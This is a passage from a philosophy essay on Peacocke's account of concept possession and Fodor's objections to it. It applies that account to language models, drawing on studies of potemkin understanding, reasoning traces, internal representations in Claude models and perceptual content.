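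He mainly argued in the review that no inferences are special to a concept. A person who has the concept *dog* can form the concept *dog bath* and infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs. But somebody could have the concept *dog* without ever having heard of dog baths. Peacocke needs inferences that are essential to the concept without being trivial, and even "dogs are animals" may not qualify. Hilary Putnam pointed out that dogs could turn out to be robots from Mars. A person who discovered this would stop inferring that a dog is an animal, but would presumably still be thinking about dogs.

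Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), turned this into a dilemma. Either every inference a person draws with a concept is essential to having it, or only some are. If every inference is essential, two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs have different concepts, and so cannot really disagree. Nobody could remember what they used to believe either, because any change of belief would change the concepts involved. If only some inferences are essential, we need a principle for choosing them. The traditional choice is those that hold because of meaning alone, as "bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to. Fodor, like W. V. Quine before him, believed nobody had explained what makes a truth depend on meaning alone.

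Peacocke tells concepts apart by what could be informative to a thinker. In the review, Fodor objected with the example of Jones, who did not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. Jones would have found it informative to be told that flammable things are inflammable, yet the two words express one concept. Peacocke said in a different context that a theory of concepts need only explain what is possible for someone who fully understands the words, including any synonyms. Fodor answered that this relies on sameness of meaning, which the test was supposed to explain.

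Fodor's case is much better for *dog* than for *and*. We can easily describe a discovery that would make us give up the inference from "dog" to "animal", but it is hard to think of one that would make us give up the inference from "*p* and *q*" to *p* while we still meant the same by "and". Fodor's own view also has a gap, since he answered only "maybe" when asked whether we can say what makes two concepts the same without mentioning what people can recognise or infer.

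### Fodor on combining concepts

Fodor's 2004 paper also argued that abilities such as sorting and inferring do not combine the way concepts do. Nobody can recognise every dog in all conditions, so a theory could demand at most that people recognise good examples in favourable conditions. But suppose there is a night-flying bluebird. Blue things are best recognised in daylight, and night-fliers at night. Someone may be good at recognising both and have no idea how to recognise a night-flying bluebird, which might be identifiable only by its song. Yet anyone with the concepts *blue*, *bird* and *flies at night* can think about such a bird. Fodor concluded that having those concepts cannot consist in being able to recognise examples.

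Peacocke replied in the same volume of the journal *Mind & Language*. He held that concepts combine at the level of what they refer to. A thing is a night-flying bluebird if it is a bird, is blue and flies at night. Someone who knows what it is for a thing to have each of these features therefore knows what it would be for a thing to have all of them, even without a method for recognizing such a bird. A concept can have a condition about recognition even if not every larger concept built from it has one.

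This answers the argument, but it relies on the claim that meeting a possession condition gives a thinker knowledge of the concept's referent. Ludwig doubts that claim because it seems to turn a description of what someone is disposed to do into an account of what they know. Peacocke's reply therefore gives reference a larger part in the theory than the list of inferences for *and* suggests.

Peacocke also answered Fodor's complaint that on such theories nobody could have a thought without somebody else to evaluate it. He argued that concepts involve standards of correctness because judgement aims at truth, which does not require an interpreter. If he is right, a machine would need states that aim at truth as judgements do in order to have concepts, and the sentences it outputs might or might not express such states. Whether it has concepts would not depend on whether people find it useful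 to describe it that way.

### Whether the account goes round in a circle

Fodor's newest argument was that sorting and inferring already require concepts. All and only triangles are closed three-sided figures, so a person who sorts shapes by counting angles and one who sorts them by counting sides will always produce the same piles, though they may be using different concepts. Bealer makes the related point that it is a logical truth that triangles are triangles but not that triangles are trilaterals. Fodor argued that a person shows they have the concept *triangle* by sorting the shapes *as triangles*, which only someone who already has the concept can do.

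Fodor applied the same reasoning to conjunction. Suppose someone accepts "John swims and Mary swims" whenever they accept both parts. This might be a reflex or a symptom of a disease. It shows a grasp of conjunction only if the person's reason for accepting the whole is that both parts are true, and to have that reason they must already have the concept.

To exclude reflexes of this kind, Peacocke requires the thinker to be compelled by an inference *because of its form*. Fodor asked what "form" could mean here. An inference's logical form is what remains when we replace everything except the logical words with letters. "John swims and Mary swims" becomes "*p* and *q*", which still contains "and", so responding to it requires the concept we are trying to explain. "Form" could also mean syntactic form, the arrangement of the symbols regardless of their meaning. But an arrangement of symbols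 does not make an inference valid, so accepting an inference for its syntax is not accepting it *as valid*. In 1994, Ludwig had raised the similar worry that recognising an inference's form seems to require at least the general concept of two contents joined by a connective.

A defender of Peacocke can answer part of this from Fodor's own theory. Fodor believed in an inner code whose symbols have meanings without anybody interpreting them. If an inner symbol can mean *and* without the thinker first taking it to mean *and*, then the structure of a thought can lead the thinker to a conclusion without the thinker representing that structure. The determination theory can then explain why the steps are valid, even if the thinker doesn't know the explanation.

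The reflex is harder to deal with. If form only has to cause the transition, a person with a sufficiently general reflex meets the condition. Peacocke must say how being compelled by an inference differs from merely changing state, and Ludwig found this missing from Peacocke's definition. Until someone explains the difference, we cannot settle whether a program whose transitions depend only on form has the concept *and*, even if we know exactly how the program works.

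Ludwig found another tension in the theory. Peacocke accepts Tyler Burge's view that a person can have beliefs involving a concept they only partly understand, because they share a language with people who understand it better. But Peacocke banned the word "red" from descriptions of the thinker's beliefs because a belief that something is red requires having the concept. If Burge is right, such a belief does not require having the concept, and the ban loses its justification. Ludwig adds that nothing else in the theory seems to depend on Burge's view, so Peacocke could have dropped it.

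*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke*, a 2001 article in *Dialogue*, repeats the charge of circularity and doubts that we can separate inferences that belong to a concept from those that depend on factual beliefs. It also argues that Peacocke's conditions violate the requirement that different people can share a concept. Its last objection, a psychological one, is that even if the theory is coherent, we may have no good reason to believe that anything in people's minds corresponds to a primitively compelling inference.

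### Implicit conceptions

In a 1998 paper, Peacocke argued that understanding often goes beyond the inferences a person already finds compelling. Suppose a woman who has learned to count is asked whether starting at zero and repeatedly adding one would eventually reach every whole number. She thinks about it and sees that it would. Nobody taught her this principle, and it does not follow from any of the sums she has learned. Peacocke explains such cases by proposing that an *implicit conception* has guided the person's use of the concept all along. Here its content would be roughly that zero is a whole number, that adding one to a whole number gives another, and that nothing else is a whole number. She may be unable to state this content, and may get it wrong if she tries.

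The problem with this change is that an implicit conception of whole numbers is a kind of knowledge about whole numbers, so a possession condition that mentions it uses the concept to describe what the thinker knows. The A(C) form was designed to prevent this. Witmer (2009), in a review of Peacocke's later book *Truly Understood*, reports that Peacocke abandoned the restriction. Peacocke thought this was acceptable because each of us can use our own mastery of a concept to work out what someone with a given implicit conception ought to conclude in a given situation. We can then check whether people do conclude it, so the claim is testable even though it presupposes the concept.

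Witmer agrees but thinks the project has changed. The original conditions were meant to explain what makes it the case that a person has a concept, whereas the new ones presuppose that the person has it and describe some of the consequences. Fodor had complained that accounts of this sort keep reintroducing the concept they were meant to explain, and in his later view Peacocke no longer disagrees with him on this point.

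*The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions. Reply to Christopher Peacocke* (1998) argues that the change was smaller than it looked. It argues that the abilities that lead us to credit someone with an implicit conception already involve practical inference, and that this pattern of inference *is* the implicit conception. The woman's skill with numbers would itself have enough structure to deal with the new question, without a separate piece of hidden knowledge.

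Peacocke also used tacit knowledge to explain how people judge what is possible and what is necessary. Wright (2001), in *On Knowing What Is Necessary*, avoids the question of whether such knowledge is legitimate by imagining a thinker who knows all of Peacocke's principles explicitly. This thinker can hardly be worse off than someone who knows them only tacitly, so if the principles would not help her, they would not help someone with tacit knowledge either.

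Wright's thinker *understands* the principles she has in front of her, but a language model may or may not understand a definition in its prompt, so we cannot conclude that writing the definition there would give the model the concept. On the 1998 view, the model must have some internal state that explains both how it uses the concept in ordinary cases and how it judges principles it has not seen before. The whole numbers would be a poor test, because textbooks state the principle about them. An invented concept that the model had learned only from examples would be a better test. If *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* is right, the model's inferences about the examples and about the new principles would only need to form one connected skill, and we would not have to find a separate state with the content of a definition.

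### *Truly Understood*

In *Truly Understood* (2008), Peacocke assigns each concept a *fundamental rule of reference*, which specifies what makes something the concept's referent. To grasp the concept is to know this rule tacitly. For *and*, the rule is that a thought of the form "*p* and *q*" is true if both parts are true and otherwise false. In 1992 Peacocke had started from the three forms of inference and derived the truth table from them. On the later view, a thinker tacitly knows the content of the truth table, and this knowledge explains why the three forms of inference are rational.

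Witmer thinks an important advantage is that the choice of inferences no longer looks arbitrary. If a single rule, together with facts about the world, explains certain uses of a concept, we can say why those uses should be essential to it. This is also the best reply Peacocke's work offers to Fodor's question about which inferences are special. Fodor could still ask what makes it true that a person knows one rule and not a slightly different one that fits everything they have ever done. Peacocke also allows that some concepts have no fundamental rule of this kind, though Witmer complains that Peacocke says very little about them.

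Witmer's main worry is that the account could become trivial. If having a concept requires tacit knowledge of its rule, and nobody can know the rule without having the concept, then tacitly knowing the rule is necessary and sufficient for having any concept. We would not need to find out anything further about *and*, *dog* or *pain*. Peacocke offers detailed accounts of particular concepts, but Witmer thinks he should have shown that these explain more than the trivial account does.

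A further difficulty is what the tacit knowledge is about. A child who has the concept *oval* may have no idea of concepts or of reference. Peacocke wants to allow for such children, but he describes the rule as specifying what makes something the reference of a concept, and it seems that only a thinker with the concept of a concept could know that. The problem is more pressing because, on his account of thinking about concepts, a person who has a concept can use their knowledge of its rule to form a concept *of* that concept, so the knowledge cannot depend on already representing the concept. Language models may be in the opposite position to the child. They have been trained on a great deal of text about concepts and reference, so they can describe the rule for *oval* in Peacocke's terms, but this does not show that the rule guides what they call oval.

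Peacocke suggests that psychology could help explain what tacit knowledge of a rule consists in. A theory might require that some of a person's judgements be explained by internal states they are not aware of, which would realise the implicit conception. Researchers could look for such states in a machine too, by checking whether changing one state changes all of the machine's judgements involving "and" together. Witmer comments that psychology would show which states realise an implicit conception, but not what a state must do to count as realising one. Researchers would need to know that before they could say whether they had found tacit knowledge of the rule or only a mechanism whose outputs agree with it.

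What a machine would need also varies from concept to concept. For *oval*, Peacocke proposes that a thinker tacitly knows that to be oval is to have the same shape as *things of this sort*, where "this sort" draws on the ability to recognise oval things by perception. For *pain*, the thinker must know that for someone else to be in pain is for them to be a subject like oneself, and to be in the same state one is in when in pain. According to Witmer, one attraction of this proposal is that people can have the concept without knowing anything about the causes and effects of pain. A machine that has never been in pain has no state of its own for another's pain to match, so it could not have the concept *pain* in the way Peacocke describes, even if it knew a great deal about those causes and effects and predicted very accurately what injured people will do.

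## Drawing inferences for reasons

A machine that has never been in pain may be unable to have the concept *pain*, but lack of experience does not keep it from having the concept *and*. A pocket calculator with logic functions always gives a true output for two true inputs, yet few people would say that it draws conclusions. Peacocke's account suggests that the calculator does not meet the requirements for doing so. A thinker has to accept a conclusion because of the form of the inference, and accepting it has to be a judgement, which aims at truth and responds to reasons.

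Suppose a neighbour tells a woman that the dog is brown and the cat is asleep, and she concludes that the dog is brown. Later she learns that he was looking into the wrong house. If she had no other evidence about the dog, she will give up her conclusion along with what he told her, but if she had also seen the dog, she will keep her conclusion. Her conclusion depends on her reasons, whereas the calculator's display only shows the result of the last keys pressed.

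### Conforming to a rule and following it

A system can stand in at least three relations to the rule "from *p and q*, infer *p*":

- It *conforms* to the rule if its behaviour agrees with the rule, whatever the cause.
- It *acts on an encoding* of the rule if some internal state encodes the rule and causes the behaviour. Changing that state would change what the system does on every subject.
- It *follows the rule for a reason* if it accepts *p* because *p and q* supports *p*.

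Philosophers disagree about what following a rule for a reason requires. Paul Boghossian proposes a demanding *taking condition*. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a change of mind counts as an inference only if the thinker takes her premises to justify her conclusion. Critics object that this excludes unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning. The condition also threatens a regress. If taking the premises to justify the conclusion is a further judgement, the thinker has to get from that judgement to the conclusion, which looks like another inference. Peacocke avoids the regress by treating basic inferences as primitively compelling, but this again raises Ludwig's complaint that the word "compelling" is unexplained.

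Less demanding accounts are based on the kind of process involved. Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes that depend on particular contents from processes that work the same way whatever the content. A model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has a content-specific process, whereas a rule of logic applies to any subject matter. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require a *bare inferential transition* to operate on representations with a sentence-like structure and to apply a logical rule geared to preserving truth. Buckner requires less, allowing that an animal can reason by comparing situations for similarity, without sentences or strict logic.

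### A gate, a theorem prover and a language model

An AND gate conforms to the truth table for conjunction. An engineer who sees a 1 at its output can infer that the first input was 1. The gate makes no such inference, since signals run only from its inputs to its output. It also has no rule-encoding state that we could change without changing the rest of the gate.

A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, stores the rule and adds *A* to its list of formulas whenever the list contains one of the form *A and B*. If a programmer replaced this rule with one that adds *not A*, the prover would draw wrong conclusions about dogs, tax and the weather alike. Some programs also record which premises each conclusion came from and delete the conclusion if a user withdraws the premises, just as the woman gave up her conclusion when she lost its premises.

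But suppose a user enters "The moon is made of cheese and the dog is brown". The prover adds "The moon is made of cheese" to its list. A student doing a logic exercise might write the same line, but she only *supposes* it and would not bet on it. A simple prover has one list, which doesn't distinguish supposing something from believing it. That distinction is a large part of what it means to say that judgement aims at truth.

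Nobody programs a language model with the rule that "A and B" implies A. If a prompt says that the dog is brown and the cat is asleep, a model asked about the dog's color will probably answer that it is brown, but it could do this by finding the words "the dog is brown" in the prompt. That shortcut would give the same answer for "The dog is brown or the cat is asleep", which doesn't imply that the dog is brown. So one correct answer doesn't show whether the model merely conforms to the rule, acts on an encoding of it or follows it for a reason.

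### Changing the words and the subject

A good test would vary the wording and the subject matter separately. "Touch that wire and you'll get a shock" contains "and" but does not imply that you will touch the wire. "The dog, which is brown, is chasing the cat" implies that the dog is brown without using "and". A system that has the concept should handle both sentences, but one that has only learned how "and" behaves in typical examples may fail on either.

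Millière and Buckner report that language models achieve near-perfect or human-level scores on various logical problems, and by 2025 the best models were increasingly good at competition mathematics that requires valid step-by-step proofs. But models have also failed at trivial variations of familiar puzzles, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. This example shows how uneven a model's logic can be, but it comes from a 2023 study of models that developers have since replaced, so it isn't evidence about current models.

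Subject matter affects language models' reasoning in some of the ways it affects people's. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. For instance, they may accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if *p*, then *q*". They do better if the rule is about underage drinkers than if it is about letters and numbers. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models showed the same pattern on these two kinds of problem and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

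This similarity does not by itself show that the models meet Peacocke's condition. The condition requires a thinker to respond to the form of an inference, so any thinker, human or not, who was always swayed by content would fail it. People arguably meet it because they usually see the mistake when someone points it out, which suggests that they grasp the form but their beliefs interfered.

There is evidence of a similar arrangement in language models. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that models can develop a circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) that handles syllogisms the same way regardless of their content. Knowledge encoded in other parts of the model can override this circuit, particularly when a valid argument has a conclusion that contradicts what the model learned in training, such as "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly." If the finding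 holds widely, such models do act on an encoding of a logical rule, but not reliably.

Training can also replace a content-specific process with a general one. In Wu and colleagues' 2025 study, the small transformer that learned to store variables in its vector space was trained to follow chains of assignments in computer programs. For example, if *a* is 3, *b* is *a* and *c* is *b*, then *c* is 3. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents, but later it developed a procedure that worked for any variables and values. Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of a process that does not depend on content. They leave open whether it would satisfy Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who would ask whether the network's vectors have the structure of sentences.

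### Potemkin understanding

A student who can state a rule but cannot apply it has not fully grasped it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models have the same problem. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. The researchers named such failures after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

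Mancoridis and colleagues represent someone's understanding of a concept as a function *f* that classifies each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct function is *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a *keystone*, such that any human who answers them all correctly must have the function *f\**. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its function differs from *f\**. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people cannot, passing a human exam does not prove that they understand.

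The researchers used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as *slant rhyme*, *Pareto optimality* and *sunk cost fallacy*. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

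| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes this scaling for making the figures look bigger. That criticism is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled.

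The post's main objection, which is more serious, is that a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either, since plenty of students memorise one for an exam and cannot apply it. The study had no human comparison group, so we do not know how much better people would have done. The post also mocks the source of the psychological examples, 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, although behavioural scientists labelled the texts. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the main objection. They simulated stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

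The literary examples raise another doubt, because language models that learn from written tokens may fail at rhyme for lack of access to the sounds. A person deaf from birth could likewise define slant rhyme perfectly and still misclassify pairs of words. This problem does not arise in game theory, where a model has everything it needs to check an example written out in numbers.

Another of the study's tests measured whether models were consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its first answer about 32 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 2 per cent. In a different check, the researchers had each model write and answer new questions about a concept, sometimes with a deliberate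 mistake, and then grade the answers. Here o3-mini's grade differed from the expected grade in 33 per cent of cases. In one example, an Anthropic model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every disagreement as a sign of misunderstanding, but some could be slips of calculation, which people who understand cousinhood also make.

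These percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and later work has used different tests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) revised its initial theory that models are very good at recognising correct definitions. The models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they could not reliably judge definitions whose context was right, and they rejected some correct ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks for examples that are not in the textbooks, which makes the self-comparison harder to pass from memory. It illustrates a bad example of *maximization* with a company that claims a function peaks at the largest value the company happened to test.

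If models do state rules that they fail to apply, the cause may be how they store those rules. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models develop separate pathways for describing a procedure and for carrying it out, because text prediction treats a description of an algorithm and a record of its steps as the same kind of task. On this account, a model that writes "from *p and q*, infer *p*" uses a different pathway when it draws inferences. The paper grants that none of the causes it identifies would be fatal alone, so training might still connect the two pathways.

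*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. Such patterns are a reason to test a model's use of a concept more widely than we would test a person's. They do not by themselves show that the model lacks the concept, because Peacocke's conditions specify what a thinker must be disposed to do and do not require its mistakes to resemble a human's.

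### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so they seem to give their reasons in advance. Millière and Buckner report that writing the steps lets a model solve problems that take many sequential steps and that it could not solve in one pass through the network. When people do a proof on paper, they use each line to derive the next. If a model used its written steps in the same way, they would be good evidence of its reasons.

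Some experiments suggest that models' answers often do not follow from the reasoning traces they write. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues found in 2025 that whether a trace was logically valid could have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. In some cases, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. A trace can therefore improve an answer even when the answer does not follow from what the trace means. For instance, the extra text might let the network do more computation or activate patterns it learned from similar problems.

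Researchers can test whether a step in a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing that step. Suppose a model writes "4 + 17 = 21" on the way to an answer. If researchers replace 21 with 22 and the answer shifts by the right amount, the answer depended on that line. If the answer stays the same, the model either corrected the error or never used the line. A correction in its later text would help to show which happened.

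For the simplest inferences, a written explanation is even weaker evidence. On Peacocke's account, the woman goes straight from "the dog is brown and the cat is asleep" to "the dog is brown". She does not need to cite a rule, and citing one would not be what made her inference good. A model that adds "by conjunction elimination" therefore shows that it knows the name of the rule, but not that it drew the inference for a reason.

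### States that a model can both report and reason with

If what a model writes can differ from what produces its answer, researchers have to look for its reasons in its internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a search in Anthropic's Claude models for internal states that the model can report and that also help produce its answers. The title alludes to a theory in neuroscience on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting adjusting one's posture, which happens unnoticed, with planning a shopping trip, which one can describe and control.

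Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. Let *h* be the activity at some layer and *h*<sub>final</sub> the activity at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word. The researchers calculated the derivative ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*, which measures how a small change in *h* affects *h*<sub>final</sub>, and averaged it over a thousand prompts. They used this average to find a direction of activity for each word in the vocabulary. A state made up of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, belongs to what they call the J-space.

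They first checked that these states control what a model reports. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active, and the model then named soccer. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model reported thinking of rugby. This is not very surprising, because the method selects states by their effect on words.

The same states also take part in reasoning. One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider"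 direction might have partly encoded "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. That swap took effect later in the network, which indicates that the model used the concept before it arrived at the number.

The J-space holds only a small part of what a model represents about a concept. In a test with 90 prompts, the researchers used another method to find the pattern for the unspoken concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

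Other tasks did not depend on these states. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, a model broke lines of text at about the right width with no number active in the J-space. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and determined its answer. So a model can use a piece of information without having it available for reporting and reasoning, much as the gate can conform to a rule that plays no further part in its workings.

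When the researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, the model lost much less of its ability to solve school mathematics problems if it could write out its working. They infer that the written lines replaced some of the internal states the model would otherwise have relied on. This counts against the view that written reasoning never contributes to the answer, although it does not show that each line accurately described the model's reasoning.

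These experiments still do not show a model following a rule for a reason. Someone who thinks an animal is a spider because it spins webs would resist the suggestion that it is an ant, since ants do not spin webs. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered as if the animal were an ant, even though its prompt still contained the words "spins webs." The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers held the new concept in place at every position in the text, so the model could not correct it. A fairer test would insert "ant" once, at an early layer, and see whether the model restored "spider" from the prompt. If it did, the web-spinning would be working as a reason for the model's answer and not just as a cause of it.

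The method also finds only concepts that a single token expresses, and exchanges worked poorly for number words. It has not located a state for *and*, and it may never do so. Tasks such as one-step recall and simple classification survived suppression, and the inference from *p and q* to *p* may be just as automatic. Boghossian's taking condition might require such an inference to be reportable, but Peacocke's condition does not. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that question from a neuroscientific perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and note that the study changed partly in response to their queries.

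### Commitment to a world

Some philosophers think that no discovery about a system's internal states could be enough to show that it draws inferences for reasons. Brian Cantwell Smith holds that judging requires commitment to a world that one's judgements can get wrong. John McDowell places judgement in the "space of reasons", where a thinker can be asked to justify what she thinks. On such views, the theorem prover would need more than a better record of its premises, because whether the moon is made of cheese does not matter to it.

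On the naturalistic accounts that Millière and Buckner describe, the right causal organisation is enough, and talk of commitment either describes more of that organisation or adds a requirement that many reasoning creatures would fail. Finding a single mechanism for conjunction in a language model would favour these accounts. Disabling it should disrupt the model's inferences from conjunctions on every subject, whether the premise uses "and", "but" or "which is brown", and should leave its knowledge of dogs and its use of "or" intact. If researchers could instead disrupt the inference about dogs without affecting the one about tax, the model would have a collection of habits and, by this standard, lack the concept. Kim and colleagues' syllogism circuit is encouraging for these accounts, but if background knowledge can override a rule, some further process is needed to correct the result.

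Testing for commitment requires a different experiment. Suppose a robot reads on a delivery note that a box contains a lamp and a bulb, and infers that it contains a lamp. It opens the box and finds no lamp. If the robot was committed to the truth of its conclusion, it should give up that conclusion, stop relying on the note, and recheck whatever else it had inferred from the note. It should do this without being told to, even if its user insists that the lamp is there. If the user had only said "Suppose the box contains a lamp and a bulb", finding no lamp should not lead to any of these revisions. A system that reacted the same way in both cases would not be distinguishing belief from supposition, and Smith and McDowell would have good grounds for denying that it judges.

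Researchers could look for the same distinction inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model says. In a related study, they tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, so they had probably picked up something other than truth. This shows that the probes were poor, but not whether the models represented statements as true.

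If a robot passed the test with the box, defenders of causal organisation would point out that some mechanism had produced each of its revisions. Smith's defenders could reply that the robot revises its records only because engineers trained it to, and still does not care what is in the box. But people also learn to correct themselves, and we judge whether they care about the truth largely by how they respond to evidence against their beliefs. Peacocke requires that judgement aim at truth, but not that an interpreter supply the aim, so a robot that responded this way across a wide range of cases would have a good claim to meet his condition.

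## Concepts tied to perception

The robot that opened the box gave up its conclusion because it saw that there was no lamp inside, without inferring this from anything it had read. Peacocke thinks that a thinker can have certain concepts only if she is ready to make judgements like this one directly from what she perceives. He calls them *observational concepts*, and his examples include *red*, *square* and *regular diamond*. A program that has only received text seems a poor candidate for having them. Adding a camera seems to make it a better candidate, but how much better depends on whether the thinker's perceptions have to be conscious.

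### Judging that a tomato is red

A woman who has the concept *red* and sees a ripe tomato in daylight is disposed to judge that it is red, and her reason is the experience itself. If she knows that a shop's lamps are red, she can decline to trust her eyes there, so Peacocke's condition applies only when a thinker takes her experience at face value.

The condition also has to specify the right experiences. Describing them as experiences in which something looks red would use the very word we are trying to explain. Smith, in *Peacocke on red and red′*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which we seem to have to define "red" by means of "looks red" and "looks red" by means of "red". To avoid this, Peacocke introduces a property he calls *red′* ("red prime"), which belongs to visual experiences and not to objects such as tomatoes. The woman needs experiences that have this property, but she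 does not need the concept of it, which only the philosopher describing her uses.

### One tile, two concepts

A square floor tile has four lines of symmetry. Two bisect its sides, and two run from corner to corner and bisect its angles. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, uses these lines to explain the physicist Ernst Mach's example of a shape that people can see either as a square or as a regular diamond. Someone who perceives the tile as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides has a reason to judge that it is a square, while someone who perceives it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles has a reason to judge that it is a regular diamond. The tile has all four symmetries in both cases, and a person can see it either way whether it lies straight or at an angle to her.

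*Square* and *regular diamond* are different concepts by Peacocke's test, because somebody could rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond. Yet being square and being a regular diamond are the same property. To explain the difference, we have to mention how a person perceives the shape. Peacocke finds the same thing in music. When middle C is played together with the F sharp above it, a listener may hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, even if she knows neither term.

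### Scenarios and protopropositions

Peacocke describes two layers of perceptual content. He calls the more basic one *scenario content*. In *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (1992), he says that we specify it by saying which ways of filling out the space around the perceiver would make her experience correct. Castellano (2018), in *Non-conceptualism, observational concepts, and the given*, sets out the procedure:

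1. Choose an origin, normally in the perceiver's chest.
2. Draw axes from it along the directions of her body: left and right, up and down, front and back.
3. For each point, say whether there is a surface there and, if so, what its texture, hue, brightness and so on are.

For a man at a library table, the description might include a smooth white surface 60 centimetres ahead and 20 to the right, where his cup is. If his experience does not settle whether the cup is 60 or 61 centimetres away, the scenario includes both arrangements. The experience is correct if his actual surroundings match one of the arrangements it allows. He does not need the concept of a centimetre or a word for that shade of white to have this experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Peacocke based his argument on perception being more detailed than the perceiver's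 concepts.

Scenario content cannot distinguish seeing a tile as a diamond from seeing it as a square. Castellano imagines that he and his wife look at the bathroom floor from the same angle, and he sees diamonds where she sees squares. The same surfaces are at the same points for both of them, so their experiences have the same scenario content. Peacocke therefore adds *protopropositions*, which represent a thing as having a property or as standing in a relation. Castellano's experience represents the tile as symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles, and his wife's represents it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides. A protoproposition contains the tile and the symmetry themselves, not concepts of them, so a child who has never thought about symmetry can have either experience.

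### Why the content cannot be conceptual

*Nonconceptual content* is content that a mental state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Peacocke needs perceptions to have such content because his account would otherwise be circular. Castellano explains the problem using the concept *red*. To have the concept, a person must be able to apply it on the basis of seeing red things. If seeing them as red already meant applying the concept, the person would need an earlier basis for applying it. That basis could be another perception, which would raise the same problem, or a thought containing *red*, which would presuppose the grasp of the concept that the account is meant to explain.

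Peacocke gives an example from learning. Suppose a teacher introduces a girl to the concept *pyramid* by showing her several pyramids. If *pyramid* is an observational concept, her experience of them must give her enough reason to apply it. But her experience cannot already contain the concept, because then she would not need the lesson. So there must be a way of seeing something as pyramid-shaped that does not require the concept *pyramid*.

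McDowell, who believes that all perceptual content is conceptual, can answer that the girl can rely on simpler concepts. Even without a general word for the shape, she can think of it as *that shape*. Peacocke replies that this requires the concept *shape*, which nobody seems to need to see a thing's shape. Two people can also see a figure in exactly the same way even if one thinks of it as *that rectangle* and the other as *that straight-sided figure*. More importantly, he thinks the experience makes the thought *that shape* possible, so the thought cannot explain the experience.

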